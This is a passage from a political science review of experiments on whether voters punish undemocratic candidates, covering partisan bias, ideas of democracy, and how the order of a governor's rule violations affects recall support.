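*When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* (Scoggins, 2022) combined and reanalysed earlier experiments to isolate these contests. In long-standing democracies, enough partisans switched to the other side's candidate to make democratic decline "highly unlikely". Scoggins was more worried about newer democracies with very popular leaders. In an experiment in the Philippines just before the 2022 presidential election, 67 percent of the incumbent's supporters stayed with their side's candidate after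 reading about undemocratic behaviour.

The danger depends on how much support the incumbent starts with. If 67 percent of the incumbent's supporters stay and everyone else votes for the opposition, a leader who starts with 60 percent of the vote keeps about 40 percent and loses. A leader who starts with 80 percent keeps almost 54 percent and wins.

The optimism about older democracies needs some caution because Scoggins sorted contests by party, and in real elections a party's candidate usually also offers the policies its supporters prefer. In Graham and Svolik's data, the punishment shrank to an uncertain 3.5 points in such contests. The Polish figures also support caution. If the gains simply add up, a candidate who shares the respondent's favourite party and position on same-sex couples gains about 40 points and loses 9 for an undemocratic position.

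In 2022, Frederiksen tested whether voters are more likely to abandon their party's undemocratic candidate when a third party lets them do so without helping the main rival. Of 2,100 people in England, some chose between a Labour and a Conservative candidate, while others could also choose a Liberal Democrat. Supporters of the two main parties were no more likely to defect when they had the third option. Those who did defect went to the Liberal Democrats instead of the main rival, which could split the opposition under the English voting system.

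Evidence from real governments complicates Scoggins's contrast between old and new democracies. Frederiksen tracked 43 countries over time, comparing experts' ratings of each government's undemocratic behaviour with its approval in opinion polls. Undemocratic behaviour lowered approval in young democracies but not in old ones. Respondents in approval polls do not choose between the government and a particular opponent, and the most established democracies had too few violations for a firm conclusion about them. Still, the pattern gives little reason to assume that voters defend democracy better as it ages. Frederiksen wondered whether people in older democracies had stopped seeing the system as vulnerable, but telling respondents in ten countries that democracy was at risk barely changed how they treated undemocratic candidates.

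### Voters who attach a smaller penalty

Some voters punish undemocratic candidates less than others do, even when those candidates offer them no special benefit. In *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right*, Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues (2023) used the same seven-country data and found the most lenient voters among supporters of far-right and nationalist parties, including Law and Justice, Alternative for Germany, Spain's Vox and the Sweden Democrats. For most undemocratic positions, these voters punished candidates about half as much as mainstream voters did. In Poland, a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost 3.4 points among Law and Justice voters and more than 13 among supporters of the liberal Civic Platform and of the Left.

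These voters might care as much about democracy as others do but care even more about immigration or the traditional family. Svolik and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each group valued a favoured policy and comparing that with how much it punished undemocratic positions. In Poland, for example, respondents who opposed both marriage and adoption rights for same-sex couples gave 12.8 more points to a candidate who agreed with them, and respondents who supported both rights gave 11.0 more. The opponents took away 4.3 points for an undemocratic position, and the supporters took away 13.0. The two groups valued their policies almost equally, so most of the difference in punishment must come from the weight they gave to democracy.

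Part of the explanation could be that far-right voters have an idea of democracy that leaves out minority rights and independent organisations. Their penalty for a ban on foreign funding of critical organisations was only 11 percent of the mainstream voters' penalty. But they were also about half as severe on candidates who steered public money to friendly districts, which concerns the fairness of elections. When asked directly how important democracy was, they gave ratings only 3 to 9 percent below average, so the usual survey question would have missed most of the difference.

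The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung also reports that Law and Justice voters rewarded some undemocratic positions, by 20.8 points for prosecuting journalists and 26.2 points for passing laws without parliamentary debate. Party loyalty probably explains some of this. The researchers considered both positions plausible only for candidates of a governing party, so Law and Justice supporters who chose such a candidate may simply have been choosing their party. The five parties whose voters appeared to reward passing laws without debate, including the German Christian Democrats and the Swedish Social Democrats, were all in government at the time. Opposition voters may likewise have been rejecting the governing party, which would exaggerate how severely they punished these positions. Across all the positions combined, Svolik and colleagues found no party whose supporters rewarded undemocratic candidates.

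In Estonia, Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden, non-voters were about as lenient toward undemocratic leaders as the far right was, though this was not the case in Serbia or Ukraine. Their leniency matters less while they don't vote. But when past non-voters in several of these countries returned to politics, they often chose far-right parties, so higher turnout would not necessarily strengthen the check on undemocratic leaders.

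Punishment of undemocratic behaviour also varies with age. Frederiksen (2023), in *Young People Punish Undemocratic Behaviour Less Than Older People*, pooled five of his experiments, with about 24,700 respondents in ten countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa. The undemocratic acts included gerrymandering, ignoring court rulings and biasing the media in one's own favour. On average, they reduced a candidate's support by the equivalent of 3.5 to 5.5 points of the vote, but the loss was only 0.5 to 1 point among the youngest respondents and 8 to 12 among the oldest. Punishment rose with age in 15 of the 17 national samples, although the difference was statistically significant in only seven of them.

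The result held after adjustments for inattention, which is often more common among young people in online surveys and could produce the same pattern. The young also reacted more strongly than the old to candidates who wanted to restrict immigration, abortion or gay marriage. Stronger party loyalty does not explain the result either, because party mattered less to the young than to the old. Frederiksen takes this as a hint that generations differ in a lasting way, though surveys from only three years cannot rule out that people become stricter as they grow older.

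### Disapproval without defection

Voters may also recognise a violation, dislike it and stay loyal. In *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (2025), Marc Jacob separated these steps by imitating the order of events in a real presidency. Polish respondents chose between a Law and Justice candidate and one from the liberal Civic Coalition in an imaginary run-off, then learned whether their candidate had won. Some whose candidate won read that the new president had refused to appoint members of another party to the electoral commission, while some whose candidate lost read that the candidate had refused to concede.

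Respondents then judged this conduct and said whether they would support the same politician next time. They clearly disapproved, whether their candidate had won or lost, but this reduced their future support little, if at all. Jacob found the same among politically informed respondents and the most committed liberal democrats, even though they criticised the conduct more sharply.

This fits outweighing better than discounting, since respondents did not excuse the act. The experiment does not show what outweighed it. Dislike of the other party is an obvious possibility, but people who had just picked a politician may also have wanted to appear consistent a few minutes later. Either reason could explain why Poles seemed more forgiving here than in the foundation's survey, where they compared new candidates each time and had no earlier choice to defend.

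### Threats from China and Russia

An American experiment on foreign threats provides the clearest sign that a violation can come to matter less to voters. In December 2023, researchers described an invented presidential candidate, Thomas Johnson, to 2,611 Americans as a member of their own party. Some read that Johnson used executive orders to bypass Congress and restricted critical media, while others read that he wanted to work with Congress and respected critical media. Respondents later read about an escalating conflict with Russia over Ukraine, an escalating conflict with China over Taiwan, or a time of peace. They then said how capable Johnson would be in that situation and how likely they were to vote for him.

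In peacetime, respondents strongly preferred the democratic version of Johnson to the undemocratic one. Under threat of conflict, they still preferred the democratic version overall, but by a significantly smaller margin. Republicans changed the most. In peacetime they had penalised the undemocratic version about as much as Democrats had, but under threat they no longer favoured the democratic one.

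The researchers' explanation is that breaking democratic rules makes a politician look tough. In two related experiments, undemocratic candidates for governor scored 20 percentage points higher than democratic ones on being "aggressive, threatening, and intimidating" and 11 to 12 points lower on warmth and competence. In the main experiment, respondents who saw Johnson as dominant were less likely to vote for him in peacetime but more likely to under threat.

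If that explanation is correct, voters may object to the violation as much as before but also see a new advantage in the candidate who commits it. The measured penalty would shrink, as it does with discounting, because the candidate's toughness offset part of it. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with an experiment that described Johnson's toughness separately from his respect for democratic rules. Respondents also could not choose a candidate from the other party, so the results apply most directly to primaries, where voters can choose a tough candidate without leaving their party.

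## Whether partisans see their own side's acts as undemocratic

Voters who forgive their own party's undemocratic acts may recognise that the acts are undemocratic. A Democrat who hears that a Democratic governor plans to ignore a court ruling may think the plan is undemocratic and still vote for the governor because the Republican candidate would cut school funding. Such voters knowingly accept the violation in exchange for policies they prefer, as voters do in Graham and Svolik's model. This trade can seem worthwhile even to people who care a lot about democracy if they expect the other party to break the rules first, a belief discussed in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*.

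Another Democrat may hear about the same plan and see nothing undemocratic in it, perhaps because the judges seem biased or because the people want better schools. This voter sees no trade-off to make. Such biased perception would save a politician votes just as a knowing trade-off does, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting votes. Either could explain Graham and Svolik's estimate that an undemocratic act counts about half as much when a co-partisan commits it.

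### Judging an act by the policy it serves

In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2023) asked people directly what they perceive. In October and November 2020, about 3,300 Americans each read four short descriptions of something an unnamed senator had done or proposed. Krishnarajan randomly varied whether the behaviour served a left-wing or right-wing policy and whether it broke a democratic rule.

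In one description, a senator hosted a dinner for a group that wanted more immigration, or for one that wanted less. In the undemocratic version, the senator also promised the group a veto over immigration laws in return for campaign donations. In another description, a senator proposed higher taxes and more generous unemployment benefits, and the undemocratic version added a ten-year ban on business leaders running for Congress. In the right-wing counterpart, the senator proposed cutting taxes and benefits, and the ban applied to union leaders.

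Respondents first said whether they approved of the behaviour, which let them vent before the main question. They then rated how it affected American democracy, from 1 (much less democratic) to 5 (much more democratic). The table shows the share who chose the lowest rating.

| Senator's behaviour | Left-wing respondents | Right-wing respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, for a policy of the other side | 46% | 48% |
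| Undemocratic, for a policy of the other side | 62% | 51% |
| Undemocratic, for a policy of their own side | 36% | 27% |

Both groups judged the same violation much more harshly when it served the other side. They were also more likely to give the lowest rating to the other side's ordinary politics, such as a dinner or a tax proposal, than to a real violation by their own side. Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of respondents did not acknowledge that an undemocratic act for a policy they liked was less democratic than an ordinary act for a policy they disliked. That figure is imprecise because it counts everyone whose political position fell in a range where the average respondent showed this bias, including people who did not show it themselves.

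Respondents also explained their ratings in their own words. Those who judged the behaviour by its politics wrote more about immigration, taxes and health care, and about "country" and "people". The others wrote more about speech, protest, campaigning and voting. Krishnarajan infers that people rationalise either by substituting their opinion of the policy for an opinion about democracy or by treating whatever is good for the country as democratic. Word counts cannot show whether people based their ratings on these reasons or came up with the reasons afterwards.

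Some respondents might have meant something unusual by "democracy", so Krishnarajan asked them beforehand which feature of democracy mattered most to them. Most chose free elections, civil liberties or an equal say for every citizen. After each description, they also rated how the senator's behaviour affected that feature. The bias remained even when the senator had violated the feature the respondent had chosen.

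In February 2021, Krishnarajan repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies. The same pattern appeared in most of them, but it was inconsistent in Israel and unclear among right-wing respondents in Taiwan and Tunisia. In most countries, more than half of the people who read about an undemocratic act meant to advance a policy they favoured did not acknowledge that it was undemocratic. The share was highest in India, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Mexico, where democracy had recently weakened, and generally lower in the most democratic countries.

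The effects were almost twice as large as in the first American study. Krishnarajan suggests that the 2020 election campaign had made Americans unusually alert to violations. The mix of descriptions may also explain some of the difference, because two of the three in the international version were policy proposals, which had produced more bias than senators' actions in the first study.

None of the descriptions named a party, so the experiment shows how agreement with a policy affects people's judgement of an act. Krishnarajan leaves open whether party loyalty has the same effect.

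### Presidential power and the party in office

In a study of presidential power, *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022) asked Americans whether they supported policies that erode democratic norms in imagined situations where their own party was in or out of power. Support was higher when their own party governed, and the increase was larger among strong partisans and people who felt threatened by the other party. The researchers call this "democratic hypocrisy".

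People might answer differently about real governments than about imagined ones. In a follow-up study, *It's Not Just Trump*, Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024) used seven rounds of an American survey between 2006 and 2021, under two Republican and two Democratic presidents. One question was whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. On average, about 27 percent of people who supported the president's party said yes, compared with 11 percent of those who supported the other party. Republicans and Democrats did not differ systematically once the researchers accounted for who was in the White House.

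The gap was much wider under divided government, when the president's party did not control all of Congress. An estimated 35 percent of the president's partisans and 9 percent of their opponents then thought a shutdown could be justified, compared with 22 and 12 percent when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. This looks like a knowing trade-off, because a president's supporters have more to gain from closing a Congress that can block the president, though they may also have come to see an obstructive Congress as the real threat to democracy. Seven rounds are also few for such a comparison.

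Littvay and colleagues also ran two surveys of their own, in August 2020 under Donald Trump and in December 2021 under Joe Biden. They asked about 16 departures from American norms, including ignoring court rulings, banning protests and governing by executive order. Between the two surveys, average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 among Democrats. In both surveys, however, Republicans were more accepting than Democrats of candidates who reject election results, and their acceptance grew after Trump lost. Majorities opposed every item except governing by executive order.

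The word "hypocrisy" suggests that people know they are applying a double standard, but the questions measured whether respondents supported the acts, not whether they thought the acts were undemocratic. It is debatable whether some of the acts are. A Democrat might see enlarging the Supreme Court as a remedy for the Republican Senate's refusal to consider Barack Obama's nominee in 2016, and Littvay and colleagues acknowledge this reading.

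In surveys reported in Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy*, most Trump and Biden supporters who rejected a "strong leader" unchecked by Congress and elections still thought their own president could be justified in acting without explicit constitutional authority. Some may have knowingly made an exception for their president. Others may not have connected the two questions, since a president can act alone in one situation without abolishing elections.

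### Noticing a violation and voting on it

In Frederiksen's five-country experiment, voters did not penalise undemocratic behaviour less when the politician belonged to their own party. He had expected them to, since people who persuade themselves that their own side's violations are not violations should punish them less. He concludes that rationalisation does not always carry over into voting, and suggests that some people who defend their party's conduct in a survey may be expressing loyalty more than describing what they see.

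Frederiksen measured voting intentions rather than perceptions, so the size of the penalty is only indirect evidence that partisans recognise violations by their own side. Someone may turn against a candidate who excuses street violence without thinking of violence as a question of democracy. Jacob's Polish experiment provides more direct evidence, because respondents criticised their own candidate's misconduct even though they stayed loyal.

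Krishnarajan's own averages also suggest that people notice violations on their own side. Among the most left-wing and the most right-wing tenth of respondents, agreeing with a senator's policy raised the senator's democracy rating by about 1 point when the behaviour was ordinary, but by only 0.5 to 0.6 points when it was undemocratic. So the violation must have lowered the rating more for a senator they agreed with than for one they disagreed with.

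In an invented example with roughly these gaps, people who like the policy might rate ordinary behaviour 3.3 and undemocratic behaviour 2.3, while people who dislike it might rate them 2.3 and 1.8. The violation then lowers the senator's rating by a full point in the first group and by half a point in the second, probably partly because ratings of the other side are already low and have less room to fall. Still, these averages are no evidence that people overlook violations by their own side in particular. People start with a higher opinion of that side's conduct and lower their rating for the violation.

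So the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Frederiksen measured how much a violation changes people's support for a candidate, while Krishnarajan's most striking findings concern people's final judgement of how democratic the behaviour is. In the invented example, undemocratic behaviour for a policy people like scores the same 2.3 as ordinary behaviour for a policy they dislike. That judgement still matters, because someone who rates both options the same has no democratic reason to defect, however much they care about democracy.

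Those ratings may not reflect what people perceive. Nearly half of right-wing respondents said that ordinary left-wing behaviour made the country "much less democratic", but it seems unlikely that so many saw a dinner or a press conference as breaking a rule. Some probably used the question to express dislike of the policy, even though they had already had a chance to do so.

Another objection is that some of the violations were too subtle. One senator ran a television advertisement with false statements, which many people would consider normal campaigning. Another wanted to stop opponents of Barack Obama's health-care law from campaigning near hospitals. When a violation is minor or debatable, respondents may rely on the policy instead, but they might react quite differently to a stolen election.

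Krishnarajan answers that the bias was larger for proposals, which contained the more serious violations, than for actions such as the misleading advertisement. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the proposals also involved more policy. A plan to raise everyone's taxes gives people more to dislike than an advertisement does, and this alone could have widened the gap. An experiment that kept the policy the same while making the violation steadily worse would separate the effect of severity from the effect of policy.

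### Different ideas of democracy

People may also disagree about what democracy requires, whichever party benefits. Someone who thinks an elected majority should get its way may not consider it undemocratic for a government to overrule the courts. Far-right voters who tolerate such acts, for example, may not see judicial limits on the government as part of democracy.

Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen, in *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* (2025), studied three views of democracy in Poland. In the liberal view, democracy includes pluralism, equal rights for everyone and limits on the executive. In the majoritarian view, whatever the majority supports is democratic, even if it weakens minorities or the media. In what they call the authoritarian view, a political system earns its legitimacy by keeping order.

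In one candidate-choice experiment, candidates expressed different views of democracy. The researchers estimated how much these views affected each respondent's choices, not just the average across the sample, and compared the result with the respondent's own beliefs. The more strongly respondents held liberal views of democracy, the more they punished candidates who departed from those views, including candidates of their own party. This held after the researchers adjusted for party loyalty and social background.

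In *The Democracy I Like* (2024), Kaftan and Gessler reached a similar result in Germany and Poland by asking people about government plans to weaken particular institutions. Respondents opposed a plan more strongly if they considered the threatened institution important for democracy, whether or not political scientists would agree. People differ even on how important elections are. In a 2020 European survey, 73 percent of Germans and Poles rated the importance of free and fair elections for democracy 10 out of 10, but 13 percent rated it 7 or lower.

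Kaftan and Gessler expected to find a group of convinced majoritarians but did not. Their respondents differed mainly in how much they supported liberal democracy, not in which rival version they preferred. Wunsch and colleagues' main result for Poland also concerns the strength of commitment to liberal democracy. Many lenient voters may therefore penalize attacks on courts and independent media less because they care less about these institutions, rather than because they have a worked-out alternative idea of democracy.

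People's politics may also shape their ideas about democracy. The researchers could not assign beliefs at random. Kaftan and Gessler point out that governments often present undemocratic acts as improvements to democracy. Voters who take their cues from such a government could come to share its view.

Different ideas of democracy explain the partisan double standard less well. A voter who consistently believed in majority rule would also let the other party overrule the courts when it won an election. In the American surveys, support for such acts rose and fell with the party in office, and in Krishnarajan's experiment the judgement changed when only the policy did. But where one party does most of the rule-breaking, as Law and Justice did in Poland, a lasting difference between the parties' voters could easily be mistaken for a double standard. That party's supporters might be lenient about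 the same acts whoever committed them, and real elections would seldom show whether they were.

### Information, lower stakes and civic education

If voters knowingly accept violations in exchange for partisan or policy gains, telling them about the violations gives them no new reason to defect. Under Graham and Svolik's model, they would have more reason to defect if doing so meant giving up less, for instance because the opponent's policies were closer to their own. Adding a third-party option in Frederiksen's study in England did not increase defection, but it left the two main parties' policies as far apart as before.

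Information is more useful to people who have not recognised a violation. *Party over Democracy?* describes two ways of pointing violations out. Some participants said how much they supported components of democracy before they evaluated a politician who violated them. Others read an explicit explanation of how a politician from their own party had broken a principle, for example that banning opponents' public gatherings violates freedom of assembly. Neither method had a significant effect on undergraduates, nearly all of whom opposed the undemocratic politicians anyway. In a demographically representative sample of American partisans, both methods reduced support for such politicians, and the explicit explanation had the larger effect.

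These results suggest that some partisans had not seen for themselves how the act harmed democracy. They may also explain why weaker reminders fail. Krishnarajan's respondents stayed biased when the question named the feature of democracy they valued most, but nobody told them how the senator's behaviour had damaged it. Frederiksen's warnings that democracy was at risk were also ineffective, and they did not identify a violation either. Frederiksen notes that such warnings can have little effect on people who see nothing undemocratic in what their party has done. Outside an experiment, the explanation usually comes from the opposition, whom a leader's supporters have reason to distrust.

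Civic education is the natural remedy if people do not value the institutions under attack. Kaftan and Gessler suggest that more citizens may defend liberal democracy if they are convinced of the case for it, but they did not test any teaching. There is reason to expect only modest effects, because Krishnarajan found the same bias among more and less educated Americans. Lessons about the value of courts might therefore make people stricter with both parties and still leave them more lenient towards their own.

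Making people happier with their democracy is a different aim and could backfire. Kaftan and Gessler found that in Poland, people dissatisfied with how democracy worked were the most willing to punish the government for undemocratic acts. Satisfaction made no difference in Germany. Some satisfied Poles may simply have liked the government that was weakening the institutions.

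## A governor who breaks the rules step by step

Graham and Svolik's respondents read about a candidate's undemocratic position and had to choose at once. Real backsliding gives voters more time and evidence. Someone who sees an elected leader break one rule may reasonably wait to see whether the leader breaks another. Yeung argues that an experiment with a single choice makes such a person look indifferent to democracy, when they may only be unsure about the leader. Yeung therefore asked Americans about the same governor after each of six acts, and varied their order to see whether that affected how soon people turned against the governor.

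### Reasons to start mildly or harshly

A leader who starts mildly can hide their intentions. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government whose reform may later allow it to violate the rule of law. Voters don't know whether the leader is an "ideologue", who wants more power only to carry out far-reaching policies, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. Voters would like some of the policy change but don't want a closet autocrat in office.

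Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, give a simplified version of the model, from which one can work out how large a reform voters will accept. Let β be the policy change that voters want, ρ the size of the reform, and α the probability that the leader is a closet autocrat. A leader who stays in office uses the whole reform, so policy moves by ρ. Voters then lose (ρ − β)² because the policy is not quite what they wanted, and an expected αρ² because the leader may be an autocrat. If they replace the leader, policy stays where it was and they lose β². They keep the leader as long as

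(ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β²

which simplifies to

ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α)

Voters who want a change of 0.3 and see a 20 percent risk that the leader is an autocrat will accept a reform of up to 0.5. If they see a 50 percent risk, they will accept only up to 0.4. A closet autocrat can therefore stay in office by proposing the same limited reform as an ideologue would. Voters who firmly oppose authoritarianism can help bring it about this way, because they may discover their mistake only after the reform has made the leader more powerful. A survey experiment in Poland by Chiopris and colleagues supported the model's implications.

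Starting harshly can also make sense, because it lowers expectations. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, by Grillo and Prato, proposes a model in which citizens judge a leader partly by how things turn out and partly by whether they turn out better or worse than expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader attacks the courts and citizens expect 7 points of harm. The leader then backs down after doing only 2 points of harm, and citizens feel relief about the other 5. If relief counts half as much as harm, it is worth 2.5 points, which outweighs the 2 points of harm, so the leader ends up more popular than if he or she had left the courts alone.

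Grillo and Prato's examples include Boris Johnson's suspension of the British Parliament in August 2019, which 46 percent of the public opposed and 30 percent supported. Johnson's net approval fell from −7 points in late July to −18 in mid-September. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful, and Johnson promised to respect the ruling. By the end of October his net approval was +2. But he had reached a new Brexit agreement with the European Union by then, so relief at his promise may explain little of the recovery.

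### Six acts in fifteen months

Yeung surveyed 4,234 American adults in January 2024. Respondents first read that a recall election lets voters remove an official before the end of a term, and that a governor can face more than one. They then read about a fictional governor of their own state who belonged to their party and shared their positions on school funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to recall the governor.

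To rank the undemocratic acts, Yeung had asked 1,568 other Americans how harmful each one was to democracy. From most to least harmful, the governor:

1. proposed to abolish the bipartisan election commission so that the governor's party would have more control over elections;
2. signed a redistricting plan that gave the party a few extra seats although its support in the polls had fallen;
3. ruled by executive order because the other party's legislators would not pass the laws the governor wanted;
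4. banned rallies in the state capital by extremists of the other party;
5. supervised police investigations of politicians and their associates;
6. barred election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities that help to run elections.

Yeung randomly divided respondents into four groups of about 1,050. One group saw the acts from mildest to most severe, another saw them in reverse, and a third saw them in an irregular order (3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6). The fourth group saw a governor do six controversial things that broke no democratic rule, such as vetoing a bill, delaying the state budget and serving constituents poorly. This group shows how many people would turn against a governor over repeated controversy alone.

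### How soon supporters turned

Yeung analysed the answers with survival curves, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here, the curves show the share of respondents who had not yet voted to recall the governor after each act. When the governor started with the mildest act, that share fell to 70 percent after the first act and 54 percent after the second. When the governor started with the most severe act, it fell to 48 percent after the first act and about 32 percent after the second.

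A hazard is the chance that someone who has not yet voted for recall will do so in the current period. A hazard ratio compares this chance between two groups. If 20 percent of the controversial governor's remaining supporters voted for recall in some period, a hazard ratio of 1.37 would mean that roughly 27 percent of the undemocratic governor's remaining supporters did so. The table shows the ratios as percentage increases.

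| Order of the undemocratic acts | Increase in the chance of recall per period, compared with the controversial governor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 37% | 24% to 52% |
| Irregular | 43% | 29% to 59% |
| Most severe first | 81% | 63% to 101% |

By the end, 18 to 19 percent of respondents in each of these three groups had never voted for recall, compared with 40 percent in the controversial governor's group. The order therefore affected how soon people voted for recall but had little effect on how many eventually did.

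Because the curves meet at the end, each percentage in the table averages over very different periods. The governor who started harshly lost far more supporters at first, but the one who started mildly lost them faster later. Between the second act and the sixth, the mild starter lost about two thirds of the remaining supporters, while the harsh starter lost roughly four in ten. Yeung reports that the data do not fit the statistical model's assumption of a constant ratio, so the survival curves are a better guide than the percentages.

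Yeung suggests two reasons why starting harshly failed. A severe first act may have made people judge everything the governor did afterwards more harshly. Or people may add up violations until they reach a limit, which happens sooner when the largest comes first. Either would explain why many respondents turned against the governor after the second, milder act. If everyone had agreed on how the acts ranked in severity and reacted only to the worst one, a governor who started with that act would have lost no more supporters after it.

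The results are weaker evidence against Grillo and Prato's theory than they may appear. In that theory, the leader's popularity falls after the attack and recovers after the retreat. Yeung's governor never retreated and committed only milder violations. The main measure also stops at a respondent's first vote for recall, so it could not detect a recovery. It would count people who turned against Johnson in September 2019 and forgave him in October as lost supporters. Yeung says the experiment was not designed to test any particular formal model.

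Rising severity had no statistically significant advantage over the irregular order. This also surprised Yeung, who had predicted before collecting the data that rising severity would serve the governor best. The reason may be that the irregular order also kept the most severe act until late, in fifth place. The experiment included only one irregular order, so others might work less well for a governor.

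### Whether most Americans would really remove the governor

Yeung concludes that most respondents were eventually willing to remove a governor who shared their party and policies, and that this result is less gloomy than those of earlier experiments. The comparison between groups is solid evidence that people object to undemocratic acts in particular, but the overall level of support for recall is harder to believe.

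Sixty percent of respondents voted at least once to recall the merely controversial governor, who was on their side and had broken no democratic rule. This may be partly because each person was asked six times. If people said yes on a whim one time in ten, 47 percent would do so at least once in six questions. Yeung notes that any effect of asking repeatedly should be the same in every group. In that case the comparisons between groups would still hold, but the 81 or 82 percent recall figures for the undemocratic governor could be too high.

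Many Republican-led states have banned or restricted private donations for running elections, with the backing of Republican governors. This was the mildest act on Yeung's list, yet when respondents read about it first, 30 percent of the governor's own side voted for recall. If real voters reacted that way, a governor with 55 percent support would fall below 39 percent. But Americans have recalled only two governors, Lynn Frazier in 1921 and Gray Davis in 2003, and neither for anything like this. The comparison is rough, because only 19 states allow such recalls and most voters probably never heard about the donation laws.

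Yeung's respondents also gave up very little by voting for recall, because nobody told them who would replace the governor. If they assumed that another member of their party would take over, they had almost no policy reason to keep him, and in Graham and Svolik's model even a small penalty for the act would then make voters defect. Voters can give up much more in a real recall. Californians who removed Davis, a Democrat, chose the Republican Arnold Schwarzenegger on the same ballot. Yeung's result is therefore compatible with the small punishments in the 2018 experiment, because people who dislike undemocratic acts can still be unwilling to elect the other party to stop them.

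Jacob's Polish experiment did include a rival from the other camp, and disapproving of a violation hardly changed how respondents planned to vote. They judged one violation instead of six, so the rival may not explain the whole difference. But as Jacob points out, voters usually can't respond until the next election, which makes the Polish set-up closer to what most electorates face.

Yeung also sees evidence against a partisan double standard, because independents were slower than partisans to recall the governor who started harshly. The experiment cannot settle this, since no partisan judged a governor from the other party. The results suggest that hostility between the parties explains only a little of why some people never voted for recall. People whose gap in feelings towards the two parties was one standard deviation larger were only two to five percentage points more likely never to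 do so.

### Whether gradual change escapes correction

The experiment supports the idea that starting mildly delays opposition to a leader. It gives less support to the stronger claim that gradual change escapes correction altogether, which also matters to the argument about gradual loss of control to AI. Most respondents eventually turned against the governor even after a mild start. But the experiment left out several things that might allow a real leader to escape correction.

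Real leaders hide their partisan motives, and voters have to connect events that are months apart. In Yeung's experiment, respondents read a plain account of every act within a few minutes, with no ordinary news in between. The description of the most severe act even revealed its partisan purpose. Yeung also left out any justification from the governor to keep the comparison clean, so the experiment cannot show how much difference justifications make.

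Even the mildest act was not a very small step. On a scale from 0 to 100, pretest respondents rated it at 50 on average and the most severe act at 68. A gap of 22 points after the first act is striking for such a narrow range. Yeung argues that people's disagreements about the ranking would, if anything, have hidden some of the effect. But the gap may partly reflect the content of the acts, since abolishing an election commission is easier to recognise as an attack on democracy than a rule about donations. The experiment also cannot show what happens when a leader takes steps so small that few people would object to any of them, or begins with something as drastic as political violence.

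Most importantly, recall votes stayed fair even after the governor moved to take over running elections. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Luo and Przeworski in which each undemocratic act makes the incumbent harder to remove, until voters can hardly do so even if they want to. This happens with popular incumbents, whom voters keep supporting because the alternative looks worse, and with unpopular ones, whose only hope of staying in office is manipulation.

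If Yeung's governor could gain this kind of advantage, the ranking of the strategies might reverse. Suppose that abolishing the election commission made the governor impossible to remove. A governor who did this first would lose the support of 52 percent of respondents but stay in office anyway, while one who left it until last would have to survive five fair votes first. Starting mildly is therefore safer only while the early acts themselves give the leader little protection, or while the leader is still too weak to get away with the later ones.

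Evidence from real elections suggests that voters punish backsliding mainly when they can see it. In *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, Hern and Jacob studied 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party that was weakening democracy sought another term. The incumbents lost 29 percent of these elections overall, with losses in 41 percent of those held in countries that were still democracies and 16 percent of those held in autocracies. Defeat was more common after highly visible repression, such as jailing opponents or closing media outlets, than after subtle measures such as packing courts. The number of institutions under attack made no systematic difference.

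These are correlations, and leaders may turn to open repression because they are already losing support. Weakening courts and legislatures also predicted defeat, although much of that weakening happens through subtle measures. Still, the link between visibility and defeat fits Yeung's finding that people act sooner when the most obvious violation comes first.

Correction can also come late. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) counted 27 instances of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule, most often because of an election or a term limit, and the successors of 15 of those leaders stopped or reversed the backsliding. But the leaders had spent nine years in office on average, whereas the first and last acts of Yeung's governor were fifteen months apart.

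## Whether the experiments measure commitment to democracy

Participants in these experiments did not have to live under the politician they chose. This is one of several reasons to doubt the results. How much each reason matters depends on whether researchers want to predict how many votes a real politician would lose for an undemocratic act or to learn how much people care about democracy.

### Choices that cost nothing

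A survey respondent who rejects an undemocratic candidate from their own party does not end up with the other party's tax policy, so they give up little by taking a principled stand. Research on corruption suggests how much survey experiments could overstate voters' willingness to punish such candidates. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) pooled the results of many experiments on whether voters punish corrupt politicians. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but nothing in field experiments, where researchers inform real voters about real politicians and then look at the election results.

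Incerti doubts both figures. Survey respondents may want to look respectable, and they give up nothing by doing so. In field experiments, the information may be too weak or may never reach the voters. If one voter in ten reads a leaflet and the readers punish the politician by ten points, the politician's vote share falls by only one point, which is hard to detect. The true punishment for corruption presumably lies between the two figures, but that range is wide enough to include both harmless and ruinous losses of votes.

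The error is probably smaller in candidate-choice experiments about democracy, because respondents at least have to give up a party or a policy, if only hypothetically. Even Graham and Svolik's average penalty of 11.7 points was far below 32. Incerti recommends interpreting such experiments through realistic combinations of traits instead of the average effect of a single trait. That is another reason to take Graham and Svolik's smaller estimate for realistic races seriously, although it is imprecise.

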